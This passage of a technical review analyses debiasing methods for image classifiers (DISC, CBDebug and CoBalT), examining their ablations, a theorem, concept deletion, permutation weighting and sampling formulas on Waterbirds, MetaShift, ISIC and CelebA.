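Choosing the right concept raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift by 8.1 points, while average accuracy rose by only 3.7 points, from 71.7% to 75.4%. There are only two test groups, cats and dogs with shelves, so the improvement went almost entirely to the class the network had been classifying less accurately. Full DISC scored 73.5% on MetaShift in the main results and 72.6% here, so the gain is uncertain by about a point.

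On Waterbirds, choosing the concept adds only 2.8 points, and the version with random images gets 22.2 of the 25.0 points that separate DISC from ordinary training. But Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the minority groups on this dataset, and that alone raised ordinary training to 76.2%. If the random version used the same weights, its concept images contributed about 10 points, still more than three times what the choice of concept contributed.

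Random images probably help on Waterbirds because the spurious feature fills the frame, so any picture laid over a bird photo also obscures the land or water. The draws also weren't entirely random. Wu and colleagues selected three concept categories for Waterbirds, and 27 of the 85 concepts in them belong to "nature". On MetaShift, random images come from the whole bank and seldom show anything like a bed.

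Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, give further evidence that untargeted blending weakens some shortcuts. They found that ImageNet networks associate a watermark with cardboard boxes, because many training pictures of boxes carry one. Adding a watermark to the test pictures lowered accuracy by 26.7 points for an ordinary ResNet-50, but by only 18.6 points for one trained with plain mixup.

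ISIC resembles Waterbirds in this respect. Random images raised AUROC by 12.9 points, and choosing images by score added another 5.8. On FMoW, random images didn't help, and the whole gain of about 4 points came from choosing images by score. That finding is less certain because FMoW results vary by almost 2 points between runs.

Mixing clearly beat reweighting, but the reweighting was mild. The weight of a training image x with label y is

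$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i P_i^{(y)}\max\big(0,\cos(b(x),c_i)\big)\Big).$$

The probabilities add up to 1 and no cosine exceeds 1, so the weight can't fall below e⁻¹, or 0.37. The most heavily weighted image therefore counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by 19 to 1, so the scheme couldn't balance them even if every concept vector were perfect. On MetaShift, FMoW and ISIC, the scheme's results are within a point of ordinary training. The comparison shows that mixing beats this formula, but it doesn't show that mixing beats reweighting in general.

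The published example command for running DISC on MetaShift also turns on ordinary data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images. Ordinary training with augmentation reached 65.7% on MetaShift. If the altered versions of DISC also used augmentation, random concept images brought no benefit on that dataset.

### Why DISC recomputes the scores

Fixing the scores lowered DISC's performance by 2.2 to 8.0 points. Wu and colleagues explain that on FMoW and ISIC, fixed scores removed the correlations of the highest-scoring concepts, but the model could then rely more on other concepts.

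A small calculation by Khani and Liang shows how this can happen. A model has one genuine input and two spurious ones, each equal to 1 in the training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each. If one spurious input is removed, they become 1 each, so the model relies 50% more on the remaining spurious input. The network's reliance on curtains could grow in the same way once beds stop being useful. With fixed scores, images of beds would still be mixed in, but recomputing the scores should start to bring in images of curtains.

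Some groups can lose accuracy even if no weight grows. Alavi analyses a model that adds up the evidence from the genuine feature and the shortcuts. Suppose that a cat's shape contributes 2 towards "cat", and that a bed or a curtain adds 1.5 or 3 respectively if present and subtracts the same amount if absent. For a cat on a bed without curtains, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is right. Once training has removed the influence of beds, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. The total for a cat with neither bed nor curtains, which was the lowest at −2.5, rises to −1. Alavi proved that in this model, neutralising another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy.

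Alavi's experiment with birds and watermarks followed the same pattern. The table lists the groups in which only that shortcut points to the wrong class.

| Shortcuts neutralised | Misleading watermark | Misleading background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Alavi's method searched again after each round of retraining, and in one run it detected the watermark only after it had corrected for the background. This supports repeated scoring, although the method measures how much an edit changes the network's output rather than how much a concept's influence varies between environments.

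But the ablation of DISC doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the scores. The fixed scores come from a fully trained network, whose gradients are a poor guide to which class a concept belongs to, so they may be wrong from the start. On FMoW and ISIC, fixed scores did no better than random images. A fairer test would freeze the scores from an early epoch of DISC, when the gradients are still informative.

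DISC scores concepts repeatedly, so it can react to what the network is learning. The network starts from random weights, and Wu and colleagues observed on ISIC that it tends to pick up spurious attributes early, so its sensitivities to them start high. Blending then makes these attributes less useful, and the sensitivities fall. On Waterbirds, the sensitivities to the spurious landbird concepts were also lower at the end of training than at the beginning.

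Blending also makes it less likely that low sensitivity reflects memorisation, since the network rarely sees the same picture twice. When Zhang and colleagues randomised half of the training labels, an ordinary network eventually fitted more than 99% of the random ones, while one trained with heavy mixup fitted only about 14%. DISC blends less heavily and doesn't blend labels, so the effect may be weaker.

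DISC blends in just as many concept images when the sensitivities fall, because the sampling probabilities depend only on the ratios between scores. Making all the variances 1,000 times smaller would leave those probabilities unchanged. When the variances are that small, chance differences between batches may largely decide which concepts rank highest, which would bring DISC close to the version with random images.

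### The theorem

Wu and colleagues also give a proof that DISC has a lower test error than ordinary training in a simplified setting. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and both are equally common. Each image consists of genuine concepts and spurious concepts,

$$x_{\text{inv}}=y\,\mu+\varepsilon_{\text{inv}},\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=\gamma_y^{(i)}+\varepsilon_{\text{spu}},$$

where the ε terms are Gaussian noise. The genuine signal μ is the same everywhere. Each entry of γ is 1 if a spurious concept is present in environment i of class y, and 0 if it is absent. In the test data, all the entries are 0. A linear classifier learns a weight for each concept by minimising squared error.

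The theorem assumes that:

- the two classes have different spurious concepts, such as beds for cats and benches for dogs;
- each spurious concept varies enough between environments for DISC to detect it;
- no single genuine concept carries much of the signal;
- the training images far outnumber the genuine concepts, and the number of spurious concepts is fixed;
- the network already represents all the concepts well.

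As the training set grows, the probability that DISC has the lower test error then approaches 1.

If μ̂ and γ̂ are the learned weights on the genuine and spurious concepts, the proof gives the test error as

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\hat\mu\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\|\hat\mu\|^2+\|\hat\gamma\|^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since the test data contain no spurious concepts, any weight on them only adds noise. Both methods learn the same μ̂, so the theorem depends on DISC having the smaller γ̂.

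This step can be checked in the simplest case, with one spurious concept per class. Let a be the average presence of the concept across the environments of its own class, and c the average amount that blending adds to the other class. The formulas in the proof then reduce to

$$w_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{a}{1+a^2},\qquad w_{\text{DISC}}=\frac{a-c}{1+(a-c)^2}.$$

A positive weight means the concept counts as evidence for its original class. The last two columns of the table give the test error if μ̂·μ and the length of μ̂ are both 1.

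| a | c | Weight, ordinary | Weight, DISC | Test error, ordinary | Test error, DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 17.9% | 16.5% |
| 1/3 | 4/5 | 0.30 | −0.38 | 17.9% | 19.0% |

In the last row DISC does worse, because so much blending has turned the concept into strong evidence for the other class. In this case, DISC has the smaller weight only if c is less than 2a. Wu and colleagues miss this condition because they treat every average presence as either 0 or 1. With a = 1, any c between 0 and 1 reduces the weight. But a concept with a = 1 is present in every environment, so it has no variance, and the theorem assumes some variance. The theorem therefore needs a further limit on how much DISC blends.

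The proof also does not account for how blending dims the training image. With equal blending and a = 1/3, the cats keep an average "bed" signal of only 1/6, while the dogs receive 1/2. This makes overshooting easier than the table suggests.

Even with that repair, the theorem wouldn't cover the groups that matter most on Waterbirds. It concerns average error on test images with no spurious concepts, whereas a waterbird on land shows the landbird's spurious concept. The theorem fits MetaShift better, because the test animals there appear only with shelves. The weight of −0.16 in the table would be harmless on those images, but it would count against a cat on a bed.

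Several of the assumptions fail on real data. In Waterbirds, both backgrounds occur in both classes, and only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The artefacts in ISIC also occur with both diagnoses. A decisive clinical sign would break the assumption that the genuine signal is spread thinly. MetaShift has 1,123 training images, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of the ResNet-50 that Wu and colleagues trained on it. A network also doesn't start with well-learned concepts.

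## Marking concepts by judgement and reweighting the training images

DISC acts on its own scores during training, so nobody can correct it when it wrongly treats a cat's eyes as a spurious concept. Enouen and Galhotra released CBDebug, a method for concept bottleneck models, in 2025 and revised it in 2026. A person or a language model reads the concepts a model uses and marks the spurious ones. CBDebug then deletes the marked concepts and retrains the model on reweighted and partly altered images, in which those concepts predict the class less well.

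### How well people agree on what is spurious

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two models, PIP-Net and Post-hoc CBM. PIP-Net learns its concepts from the training images and doesn't name them. Each concept is a kind of small image patch, such as a piece of bamboo, and a model has roughly 100 to 200 of them. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score images on written concepts from a bank. A sparse linear layer keeps only about 10 to 30 of these concepts and adds up their weighted scores.

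Six graduate students in computer science marked concepts for both models on Waterbirds and MetaShift. For PIP-Net they saw the ten patches that activated a concept most strongly, and they could also open three whole images. For Post-hoc CBM they saw only the words. Two students marked each trained model, and their average agreement was as follows:

| Concepts | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
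| Image patches (PIP-Net) | 97.9% | 82.4% |
| Text (Post-hoc CBM) | 51.4% | 44.8% |

Enouen and Galhotra don't say how they calculated agreement. If it is the share of concepts on which two students made the same choice, the text figures are about what coin flips would give. If it is the overlap between two lists of marked concepts, the figures are less alarming. Two lists of six concepts with four in common would share four of eight distinct concepts, an overlap of 50%.

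Either way, words seem to be harder to judge than patches. The model's five strongest concepts for "cat" on MetaShift included "bookcase" and "mouse". A bookcase is part of the background, but "mouse" could mean a computer mouse on a desk or the animal, which shares features with a cat. Patches would show which meaning applies. Among the bird attributes, "green primary color" is meant to describe plumage, but it fits a forest equally well.

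The students also knew what to look for, because their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow and warned them that the text bank contained potentially spurious concepts. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people rejected a faulty model only when they had both concept scores and such a warning. The agreement figures therefore don't show whether people would notice a shortcut unprompted. Telling birds from backgrounds also takes no expertise, unlike judging "regression structures" in a skin lesion.

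Enouen and Galhotra also had a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judge the text concepts. They told it to call a concept spurious if the concept isn't a physical attribute of the object and may go with the label only because of bias in the data. On average, it marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models of 2026, which would probably apply the definition more reliably, but they would still be given only the concept's name, such as "mouse".

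### Why deleting the marked concepts isn't enough

In a linear bottleneck model, deleting a concept means setting its weight to zero. On Waterbirds, deleting the marked concepts lowered Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% when the students did the marking and to 2.5% when GPT-3.5-turbo did.

A small example shows how removing a spurious concept can do so much damage. Suppose a model computes

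$$s=1\times\text{beak}+3\times\text{water}-2$$

from concept scores of 0 or 1, and predicts "waterbird" when s is positive. Only waterbirds have the beak in question.

| Picture | Score before | Prediction | Score without "water" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | Right | −1 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | Wrong | −1 | Wrong |
| Landbird on water | 1 | Wrong | −2 | Right |
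| Landbird on land | −2 | Right | −2 | Right |

Without "water", the model classifies every bird as a landbird, even though the beak separates the two classes perfectly. The constant −2 suited a sum that included water. Changing it to −0.5 would make all four predictions correct.

A model without a constant can have the same problem. CLIP's similarity scores for a single concept typically range from about 0.1 to 0.3 (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, 2026), so even a picture without water gets a positive score for "water". If "water" has a weight of 20, deleting it lowers every image's total by at least 2.

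The CBDebug results fit this explanation. On CelebA, deletion cut average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%. About one person in seven in the dataset is blond, so a model that labelled everyone blond would score about 14%. On Waterbirds with GPT-3.5-turbo's marks, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 20.7 points across runs, although worst-group accuracy was always close to zero. Some of the models probably labelled nearly every bird a landbird, and others nearly every bird a waterbird.

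Enouen and Galhotra instead suggest that a model with so few concepts relies too heavily on the dominant shortcut and too little on the genuine concepts, so it has little left to classify with once the shortcut is deleted. Their explanation may also be true. Deletion helped slightly in PIP-Net, which has many more concepts, raising worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 55.0% on MetaShift.

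Retraining the linear layer after the deletion gives it a new threshold and new weights. With Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy to 33.2% with the students' marks and 38.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the model also began to rely on new background concepts. The original model relied on "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After the deletion and plain retraining, its five strongest concepts for landbirds included "bamboo", and those for waterbirds included "water". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

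This happened because the judges saw only the concepts to which the model gave some weight, so the rest of the bank stayed available, including other names for the same backgrounds. Marking the whole bank at the start would prevent this failure, and a language model could easily read the 533 names in the Waterbirds bank. It wouldn't help when the score for a legitimate concept also reflects the background. CLIP's score for "olive upper tail", for instance, may rise with green foliage. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, warned that deleting concepts can't prevent shortcuts when the part of the model that scores concepts is incomplete or mixes them up.

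### Where deletion does work

Other researchers have deleted background concepts from Waterbirds models without retraining and seen large gains. One of these models, from *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026), replaces the linear layer with a different way of combining concept scores. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after deletion, with standard deviations where reported.

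| Model | Who chose the concepts to delete | Concepts before deletion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Researchers | 5 per class | 57.5% | 71.3% |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | Dataset's definition | 57 | 46.5% | 68.3% ± 10.1 |
| PIP-Net | Students | 100–200 | 71.9% | 74.4% ± 2.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM | Students | 10–30 | 25.8% | 13.9% ± 15.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM | GPT-3.5-turbo | 10–30 | 25.8% | 2.5% ± 1.1 |
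| Bénard and colleagues, non-linear | Researchers | 10 per class | 34.9% | 11.7% |

The number of concepts can't be the whole explanation, because Rao and colleagues had the fewest and still gained 13.8 points. They trained their classifier without a constant term, and their sparse autoencoder gives most concepts a score of exactly zero in any one image, so deleting "beach" and "canoeing" takes little or nothing from the score of a gull in a forest. The concepts they kept were also fairly balanced, with "sparrow", "parrot" and "crow" for landbirds and "gull" and "ducks" for waterbirds. Accuracy fell by less than two points on each of the two groups in the training data.

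Kazmierczak and colleagues combine concept scores with Choquet integrals, which are weighted averages that also take pairs of inputs into account. For scores u between 0 and 1,

$$C(u)=\sum_j a_ju_j+\sum_{j<l}\Big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\Big),$$

where no weight is negative and all the weights add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum is high if either is. One layer of these integrals combines the concepts into eight intermediate scores, and a second layer turns those into class scores.

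Deleting a concept means setting every weight that involves it to zero and scaling up the remaining weights in the same integral until they add up to 1 again. Suppose one integral gives "water" a weight of 0.6, "beak" 0.3 and "webbed feet" 0.1, and gives pairs of concepts no weight. After "water" is deleted, "beak" has 0.75 and "webbed feet" 0.25. A waterbird on land that shows both features scored 0.4 before and now scores 1. The rescaling keeps the integral's range at 0 to 1. Without it, the next layer would receive systematically lower inputs.

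The conditions were also favourable, because Kazmierczak and colleagues took the nine spurious concepts from the dataset's definition, which ruled out marking the wrong ones, and 48 other concepts remained. Leaving the nine out from the start of training gave 60.3% accuracy on the worst group, which isn't clearly worse than 68.3% given the spread. On CelebA, deletion raised worst-group accuracy from 23.9% to 37.8%, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

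Bénard and colleagues used the same Waterbirds bank as CBDebug. Their model fits a curve to each concept's score using gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) and adds up the results. Deleting the background concepts left only "hooked seabird beak", "duck-like body", "gull-like body" and "tree-clinging-like body". Accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 89.3% to 36.1%. As in the example above, the model was now classifying most birds as landbirds, and Bénard and colleagues also blame poor calibration. After the model was retrained on those four concepts alone, its accuracy on waterbirds on land, its worst group, was 41.3%, compared with 34.9% originally.

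Their results for an ordinary linear layer are harder to interpret. After the deletion, it reportedly scored 100% on both common groups and 0% on both rare ones. Bénard and colleagues call this a trivial predictor, but a model that always gave the same answer would get every image of one kind of bird right and every image of the other kind wrong. The reported scores match a classifier that relies entirely on the background. That is hardly possible once the background concepts are gone, so the table may contain an error.

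They also tested deletion on a MetaShift task with five classes, in which the training beds appear mostly with cats and the test beds with dogs. Deleting "cat" reduced the linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, but their non-linear model's only from 87% to 82%. They conclude that the linear model relied entirely on the shortcut. However, it had recognised 78% of the beds in pictures with dogs, so it can't have needed a cat in the picture. Either its "cat" concept also responds to dogs, or the deletion lowered the "bed" score of every image enough for another class to score higher.

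Deleting concepts can also work on models that aren't concept bottlenecks, as it did for Vitry and colleagues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* reports that removing land concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" by hand raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%, while the paper's automated selection gained 23 points.

The successes seem to depend on having enough genuine evidence left and a threshold that still suits it. These experiments don't separate the two conditions, but refitting only the threshold after a deletion would do so with little computation.

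### From marks to weights

CBDebug's retraining starts by running every training image through the original model and recording its scores on the marked concepts, such as "lake", "harbor" and "forest". Each image's list of scores, v, replaces the group label that Group DRO would need, without requiring a threshold above which an image counts as showing a lake.

The next step turns the scores into weights by a method called permutation weighting, which Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi introduced in 2021:

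1. Pair each image's concept scores v with its class y.
2. Make a second set by shuffling the classes among the images, which breaks any link between v and y.
3. Train a classifier to estimate η, the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set.
4. Give each training image the weight u = η/(1 − η).

A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled data, so η is high and the image gets a large weight. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier is perfect, the odds equal the ratio of the two frequencies:

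$$u=\frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y,v)}=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid v)}.$$

These weights make the marked concepts independent of the class. For the Waterbirds dataset, we can calculate them by letting v be the true background. Waterbirds make up 1,113 of the 4,795 training images, or 23.2%, but only 56 of the 3,554 images with land, or 1.58%. Each image of a waterbird on land therefore needs a weight of 0.232/0.0158 = 14.7. The table compares the weights for exact independence with the average weights that CBDebug estimated from one student's marks.

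| Group | Images | Weight for independence | CBDebug's average weight | Images × CBDebug's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 3,848 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 534 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 | 398 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 634 |

CBDebug's weights only partly correct the imbalance in backgrounds between the two classes. In the original data, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land, a gap of 90 percentage points. The weights change these shares to 88% and 39%, a gap of 49 points. Exact weights would make both shares 74%.

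Even so, the reweighting removes most of the advantage of predicting from the background alone. In the unweighted data, such predictions are right for 95% of images, while always answering "landbird" is right for 77%. Under CBDebug's weights, the figures are 83% and 81%. A model that already uses features of the bird could still become more accurate by also using the background.

The estimates fall short partly because the classifier uses only concept scores, and a CLIP score for "lake" is an imperfect guide to whether the image contains a lake. The classifier also has just 56 waterbirds on land to learn from. Enouen and Galhotra split the data into five parts and estimate the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the other four. With ten parts, the average weight for waterbirds on land rose to 8.3, and with two parts it fell to 5.5, presumably because the classifier had fewer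 training examples. Averaging over more shuffles lowered the average weight slightly.

However, a partial correction may reduce the risk that the model just memorizes a few particular birds. With CBDebug's weights, 56 pictures supply 39% of the total weight for waterbirds, compared with the 74% they would supply with exact weights.

Weighting removes the link between the class and everything in v, including concepts marked by mistake. If a judge marks "gull-like body", CBDebug will make the classifier rely less on gulls as evidence for waterbirds. The same happens to a lesser degree if the score for "beach" rises whenever there is a gull in the picture. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, as in Waterbirds-100, there are no waterbirds on land to give extra weight to.

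### Altering the low-weight images

The last step before retraining adds the marked concepts to pictures that follow the usual correlation. CBDebug gives each image a probability of alteration

$$p_{\text{aug}}=\left(\frac{u_{\max}-u}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

so the image with the largest weight is never altered and the one with the smallest always is. Enouen and Galhotra set γ to 2 on most datasets and to 5 on ISIC. Applying the formula to the average weights in the table, with γ = 2, gives 100% for waterbirds on water, 85% for landbirds on land, 42% for landbirds on water and 0% for waterbirds on land. With γ = 5, the middle two fall to 67% and 11%. In practice more images are altered than this, because the largest weight of any single image is well above its group's average.

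For Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug blends a generated picture of a marked concept from the DISC bank into the training image at a fixed proportion of 25%, whereas DISC's blends average 50%. For PIP-Net, it pastes five patches showing marked concepts into the image. The image keeps its label in both cases.

In Enouen and Galhotra's example, a waterbird on water receives a picture of bamboo. But CBDebug picks the concept at random from everything the judge marked, so the same bird could instead receive a picture of a lake, which would not weaken the correlation. DISC avoids this by recording which class each concept favours. CBDebug's marks apply to the whole task, which also causes problems when a concept is genuine for one class and spurious for another, as an aeroplane would be in a task with "aeroplane" and "runway" as classes. Enouen and Galhotra list this among the method's limitations.

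### Results

After the weighting and mixing, PIP-Net trains all its layers for another 30 epochs. In Post-hoc CBM, only the linear layer is retrained. The table gives AUROC for ISIC and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. The figures after ± are standard deviations, taken over six marking sessions for the models retrained with student marks and over three trained models for the rest.

| Model, data and judge | Original | Plain retraining | Weighting only | Mixing only | Both (CBDebug) |
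|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds, students | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift, students | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds, students | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 51.9 ± 16.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift, students | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
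| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 58.3 ± 6.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 87.5 ± 2.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CelebA, GPT-3.5 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 51.3 ± 3.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ISIC, GPT-3.5 | 39.3 ± 3.7 | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 52.6 ± 5.2 | 18.6 ± 8.1 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

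CBDebug beat the original model in all eight tests. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are too large to be noise, even with a standard deviation of 16 points, but the MetaShift gains of three to five points are less certain. This version of MetaShift has 2,738 training images, while the one in DISC's experiments has 1,123. CBDebug's gain on CelebA was real, but it also lowered average accuracy there from 76.2% to 68.7%.

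The largest gains start from very weak models. A worst-group accuracy of 51.9% on Waterbirds is below the 63.7% that Wu and colleagues got from ordinary training of a standard network. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 65.1% and 72.0% for two other bottleneck models, 86.0% for Group DRO, and 92.9% for a method that retrains only the last layer on images balanced across the groups. CBDebug's best result, 79.4% with PIP-Net, is good for a bottleneck model but lower than what methods that use group labels can achieve.

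Enouen and Galhotra also compared CBDebug with two methods that don't use a judge. On Waterbirds with PIP-Net, Just Train Twice got 71.7%, no better than the original model. Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network does badly on, got 75.4%. They also tested ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that, like CBDebug, can use a person's marks. It penalises PIP-Net for responding to stored examples of spurious patches, and got 71.6%. They report no comparison with DISC.

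The students' disagreement over text concepts seems to have done less harm than expected. One reason may be that the scores for "lake", "harbor" and "sea" all rise with water in the picture, so a student who marks only one of them still provides most of the information needed for weighting. Marking too many concepts badly hurts deletion but probably matters much less when the model is retrained with weights. GPT-3.5-turbo's marks on Waterbirds led to the worst result for deletion and, by a small margin, the best for CBDebug.

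Mixing contributed little to Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. Weighting alone did slightly better than weighting and mixing together, though the difference was far smaller than the spread. A higher γ alters fewer images, and as γ approaches infinity, only the weighting remains. For γ between 1 and 10, worst-group accuracy stayed between 58.3% and 62.5% with no clear trend.

On ISIC, mixing alone lowered AUROC from 39.3% to 18.6%. On these trap sets, this drop means the model relied on artefacts even more than before. Blending may hide the fine structure of a lesion more than it hides a ruler or a dark corner, which would leave the artefacts as the clearest evidence in the picture.

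### Why weighting helps here

Reweighting performed poorly in the DISC experiments, but no image in those experiments could have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. CBDebug's weights differ more. Its average weight for waterbirds on land is 12 times its average for waterbirds on water.

The effect of weighting may also depend on which part of the model is retrained. On Waterbirds, weighting alone raised worst-group accuracy by 29.8 points in Post-hoc CBM with the students' marks, where only a linear layer was retrained, but by only 2.3 points in PIP-Net, where the whole network was. Once a large network has fitted nearly every training image, the loss on those images is close to zero, so multiplying it by seven changes very little. A linear layer with a few dozen concepts can't fit every image, so the image weights determine which mistakes it makes. This explanation would also fit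 Hill and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layer tends to help the worst group when the images are better balanced across groups.

The evidence for this second explanation is weak. PIP-Net started at 71.9% and Post-hoc CBM at 25.8%, so PIP-Net had much less room to improve. On MetaShift the contrast disappears: weighting alone gained 3.7 points in PIP-Net and 2.8 in Post-hoc CBM. Retraining only the last layer of PIP-Net with the same weights would test the explanation more directly.

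## Balancing every concept without choosing a culprit

CBDebug weakens the link between a class and the concepts a judge has marked, so a concept the judge misses can still influence the classifier. Two methods from 2024 skip the marking and try to keep every concept they can find in a dataset from occurring mainly with one class. CoBalT (concept balancing technique), by Arefin and colleagues, changes how often training draws each image. ConBias, which Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, generates new images for scarce combinations of classes and concepts.

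### Concepts without names

CoBalT needs no concept bank. A network turns each picture into a grid of patches, with a vector y_p for each patch, and a handful of other learned vectors, called slots, compete for the patches. This is slot attention. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the share of patch p that goes to slot i is

$$A_{ip}=\frac{\exp(s_i\cdot y_p/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j\cdot y_p/\tau)}.$$

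A smaller τ gives the slot that best matches a patch a larger share of it. Suppose there are two slots, and a patch of water has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one and 0.7 with the other. With τ = 0.1, one of the values Arefin and colleagues use, the first slot gets 88% of the patch. Each slot's vector z_i is the sum of the patch vectors, weighted by the slot's share of each patch. Arefin and colleagues use four slots, which on Waterbirds tend to cover parts of the bird, trees or water.

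The vector for water still differs a little from picture to picture. CoBalT therefore learns a dictionary of K vectors, C_1 to C_K, and assigns each slot to the nearest one:

$$k(i)=\arg\min_j\;\Big\|C_j-\frac{z_i}{\|z_i\|}\Big\|^2.$$

Each dictionary entry is a concept, and a picture can belong to several, such as one for water and one for a bird's body. The network learns these concepts without class labels. Two copies of it receive different crops of the same picture, and one copy predicts which dictionary entries the other has assigned to the regions where the crops overlap.

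The user must choose the dictionary size. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% with four entries and between 86.7% and 88.3% with eight, 12 or 16. Using too many slots lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where they split the images into smaller fragments.

### Drawing the images

CoBalT then trains a separate classifier. To fill each place in a batch, it picks a concept c at random, picks a class y within that concept, and picks a random image of that class. If T_{c,y} is the set of images of class y that contain concept c, the probability of picking the class is

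$$w_{c,y}=\frac{1}{|T_{c,y}|},\qquad p_{c,y}=\frac{w_{c,y}^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}w_{c,y'}^{\lambda}}.$$

Suppose that one concept is "water" and that it contains exactly the 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds that appear on water in the Waterbirds training set. With the sampling factor λ at 1, the probability of picking "landbird" is

$$\frac{1/184}{1/184+1/1057}=\frac{1057}{1241}=0.85.$$

Waterbirds made up 85% of the images with this concept in the data, but landbirds make up 85% of those drawn using the printed formula. The formula therefore reverses the correlation, although Arefin and colleagues say they aim to balance the classes within each concept.

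The origin of λ may explain this. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduced λ in a method called SPARE, which gives the weight to each image instead of each class. A cluster of n images then has total weight n × n^(−λ), which is the same for every cluster when λ is 1. The table shows the share of landbirds among the draws for "water" under each reading.

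| λ | Weight per class, as printed for CoBalT | Weight per image, as in SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 85% |

Arefin and colleagues set λ to 2 on Waterbirds, so both readings go well past an even split. Their released code would show which version the experiments used.

Yang and colleagues also give a reason to want balance. They proved that early in the training of a simple two-layer network, the contribution of a spurious feature s to the output for class c grows in proportion to

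$$\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where v_s is the feature's vector, the two counts are the images of each class that show it, and n is the size of the training set. If both classes show water equally often, this contribution is zero. If landbirds show it more often, water starts to count as evidence for "landbird".

Going past balance within a concept can still bring the whole set of draws closer to balance. Suppose the dictionary has four entries: land, water and two parts of the bird that appear in every picture. Half of the draws then start from a bird part, and these leave the backgrounds as lopsided as before, with 95% of each kind of bird in its usual habitat. The draws for land and water have to compensate:

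| Rule for choosing the class | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 95% | 5% |
| Even split | 72% | 28% |
| Printed formula, λ = 1 | 34% | 40% |
| Printed formula, λ = 2 | 14% | 38% |

In this example, λ = 1 almost removes the correlation, while an even split leaves half of it. With more or fewer background concepts, a different λ would work best. Arefin and colleagues choose λ by how well separated the clusters are, which doesn't show how many clusters are backgrounds.

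The lack of a selection step is a drawback here because CoBalT applies the same rule to genuine features. Suppose that an entry for webbed feet contains 400 waterbirds and, by mistake, four landbirds. Under the printed formula with λ = 1, 99% of the draws from this concept are landbirds, so the same four pictures appear repeatedly. This problem doesn't arise when a concept occurs in only one class, because there is no other class to draw from.

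### Results with one shortcut and with two

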